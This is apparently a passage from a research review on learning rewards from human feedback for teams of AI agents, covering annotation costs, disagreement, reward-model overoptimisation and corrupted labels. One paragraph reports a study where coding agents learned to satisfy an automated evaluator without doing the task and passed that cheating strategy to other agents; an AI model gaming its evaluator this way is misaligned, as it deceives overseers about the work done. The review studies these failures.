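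That result is good evidence for learned rewards, but they still required human work. For each of the two longer tasks, 50 people gave ten minutes of feedback each, which adds up to more than eight hours per task. People also chose the five-second window and the 5 per cent threshold, and the agents had a simple reward for finishing the task while people were giving feedback.

Voting also treats disagreement as error. That makes sense when everyone judges the same agent by the same standard, but it could discard useful information about a mixed team. If the judge for surface mounting likes a run and the judge for assembly doesn't, both may be right. Even with a single agent, people may want different things. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested crowd labels and suggests that these labels may mix several distinct preferences, which methods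 built for one annotator struggle to capture.

People seem to agree least on the kind of quality that is hardest to write down. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated video clips of trained robots. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task but only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. This is a problem for the argument that comparisons can capture smooth handoffs or graceful motion. (They agreed well on the humanoids, but only because nearly all of those looked terrible.)

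Human labels may also add to a written reward without replacing it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a robot driving off-road, along with reasons such as "safe clearance". Adding the learned reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. People still supplied a full task reward, the features the reward model could use, the list of possible reasons and the weight on the learned reward.

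Few studies have people judge a team. In one of them, *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated chefs to make and deliver a salad. Training paused at most five times so that a person could watch recordings and comment in ordinary language, for example that the red chef should be responsible for fetching the onion. A language model identified which chef each comment concerned and turned the comment into a reward by filling in a template, such as a penalty for distance from the onion.

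The method increases the weight of a comment's reward if the chefs then do better on the original reward, and reduces it if they don't. In a kitchen with a dividing counter, the average return was 102.7 with this adjustment and 68.7 without it. A designer with no trusted reward could not make the adjustment, and so might expect a return closer to 68.7. Even that may be optimistic, because training still included the original reward for delivering salads.

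Other studies involve people and teams but do not train on people's judgements of teams. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023), 20 people cooked with a software partner, but programs supplied the preferences in the learning experiments. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) had people assess complete nine-player games of Werewolf without knowing which version of the model had played, but used their assessments only to evaluate the finished system. No study seems to have used separate human judges to teach each role in a mixed team.

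### How training exploits a learned reward

A reward model that is accurate on average can still lead agents to learn the wrong behaviour, because training favours behaviour with a high predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training can therefore concentrate on cases where the model greatly overestimates the reward.

Suppose a reward model scores 100 ways of running the phone line that are all truly worth 5, and its errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score will be about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 ways, the highest predicted score will average nearly 9, but the line will be no better. The line will get worse if the errors are larger for unusual behaviour that the comparisons never covered.

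In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model against them. As optimisation moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model can slow this, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less.

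Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of comparisons. Let M be that number and K the divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In their simplified model, the true reward can rise by at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the other term, a larger K does not raise it, however well somebody fits the reward model, and further training risks exploiting its errors.

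More comparisons raise the limit slowly. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The best gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The tests involved no people. The designer still has to decide how far to let training go.

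There seems to be no comparable scaling law for teams, but the theory suggests that larger teams need far more comparisons. If agents act independently given what they observe, their divergences add up, so three agents with a divergence of 2 each give the team a divergence of 6. If we set ln M equal to the divergence, one such agent needs about 7 comparisons, three need about 400 and six need about 160,000. These numbers are not a forecast, because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model can apply what it learns from one combination of actions to another. Still, a limit on each agent's training that is safe for one agent may not be safe for a large team.

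Exploits can also spread between agents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied coding agents that had learned during reinforcement learning to satisfy an automated evaluator without doing the intended task. Other agents, including ones that ran on stronger models, picked up the strategy from these agents' code and from shared memory. The strategy also crossed roles when agents trained as coders wrote plans for cheating that previously honest coders carried out. The evaluators were not learned reward models, but the result suggests that in any mixed team, checking each role's reward separately could miss an exploit that one agent learned and another used.

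### When some of the feedback is false

Feedback can also be deliberately wrong. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* considers a fixed set of m comparisons between pairs of recordings. Each comparison has one label for each of n agents. An attacker can inspect all the data and change a share ε < 1/2 of the comparisons in any way, including altering the recordings themselves.

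The method first fits a reward for each agent while discarding comparisons that look corrupted. Then, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof about unilateral coverage, it picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap (the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone).

If the recordings cover every direction in which behaviour can vary, the true Nash gap is at most of the order

nε + n/√m

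(The exponent on ε is in fact slightly below 1.) The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first does not, so more data cannot make up for a constant share of false data.

Under unilateral coverage, the data show only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it, and the first term becomes n√ε. The table compares the two bounds for three agents when 1 per cent of the data are false. It omits constants, such as the length of the recordings, so only the relative sizes of the bounds are meaningful.

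| Comparisons | Full coverage | Unilateral coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| **1,000,000** | 0.033 | 0.303 |

With unilateral coverage, the designer would have to cut the share of false data to a quarter of its original level to halve its effect. Both algorithms are also too slow to run in practice. A faster version aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a joint action and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The effect of false data is still of order n√ε.

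The same mathematics applies to honest teachers who make consistent mistakes. Teachers' ordinary wavering between similar runs does not count as corruption, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for it. But a single wrong label corrupts a comparison, so if ten teachers each misjudge a different 2 per cent of the pairs, a fifth of the comparisons are corrupted.

This protection also requires design work. Somebody has to estimate the false share, because the trimming step takes it as an input. The theory also assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, so somebody has to choose features that can express what each role should do.

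### An experiment that could decide

A convincing test would need a mixed team and a task with no trusted reward. The search team of aircraft and ground vehicles described earlier could work if its goal included something hard to write down, such as handing over targets smoothly without wasting another vehicle's battery.

The researchers would randomly assign people either to write and tune a reward by hand or to judge the behaviour of one role each. The researchers would then learn a reward from those judgments. Both approaches would use the same learning algorithm and computing budget. Several independent groups should try each approach, because otherwise one talented designer could decide the result.

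The total should include every hour of human work. For the judges, this includes choosing the recordings, writing instructions, deciding how to combine the roles and fixing the reward after a failed training run. Recording who worked those hours would also help. A factory might prefer 15 hours from people who know the machines to 10 hours from a reinforcement learning specialist, even though the total would be higher.

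People who neither wrote the rewards nor judged the training runs should score the results without knowing which method produced them. The Werewolf study shows how to prepare matched pairs of complete games for scoring. About 200 independent comparisons would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a method that wins 60 per cent of the time from one that wins half. Video can hide important failures, so the scoring should also include direct measurements. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) did this for driving rewards written by 14 robotics experts, counting collisions and other violations that were not among the features available for the reward.

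If the judges' teams did equally well after clearly fewer hours, learning would have removed some of the design work. If the hours were similar, the work would only have shifted to instructions, recordings and weights. The researchers could then replace one type of vehicle with a faster one and count the hours each group needed to get its team working again. A learned reward that still worked after this change would have an advantage even if the first version had taken just as long to make.
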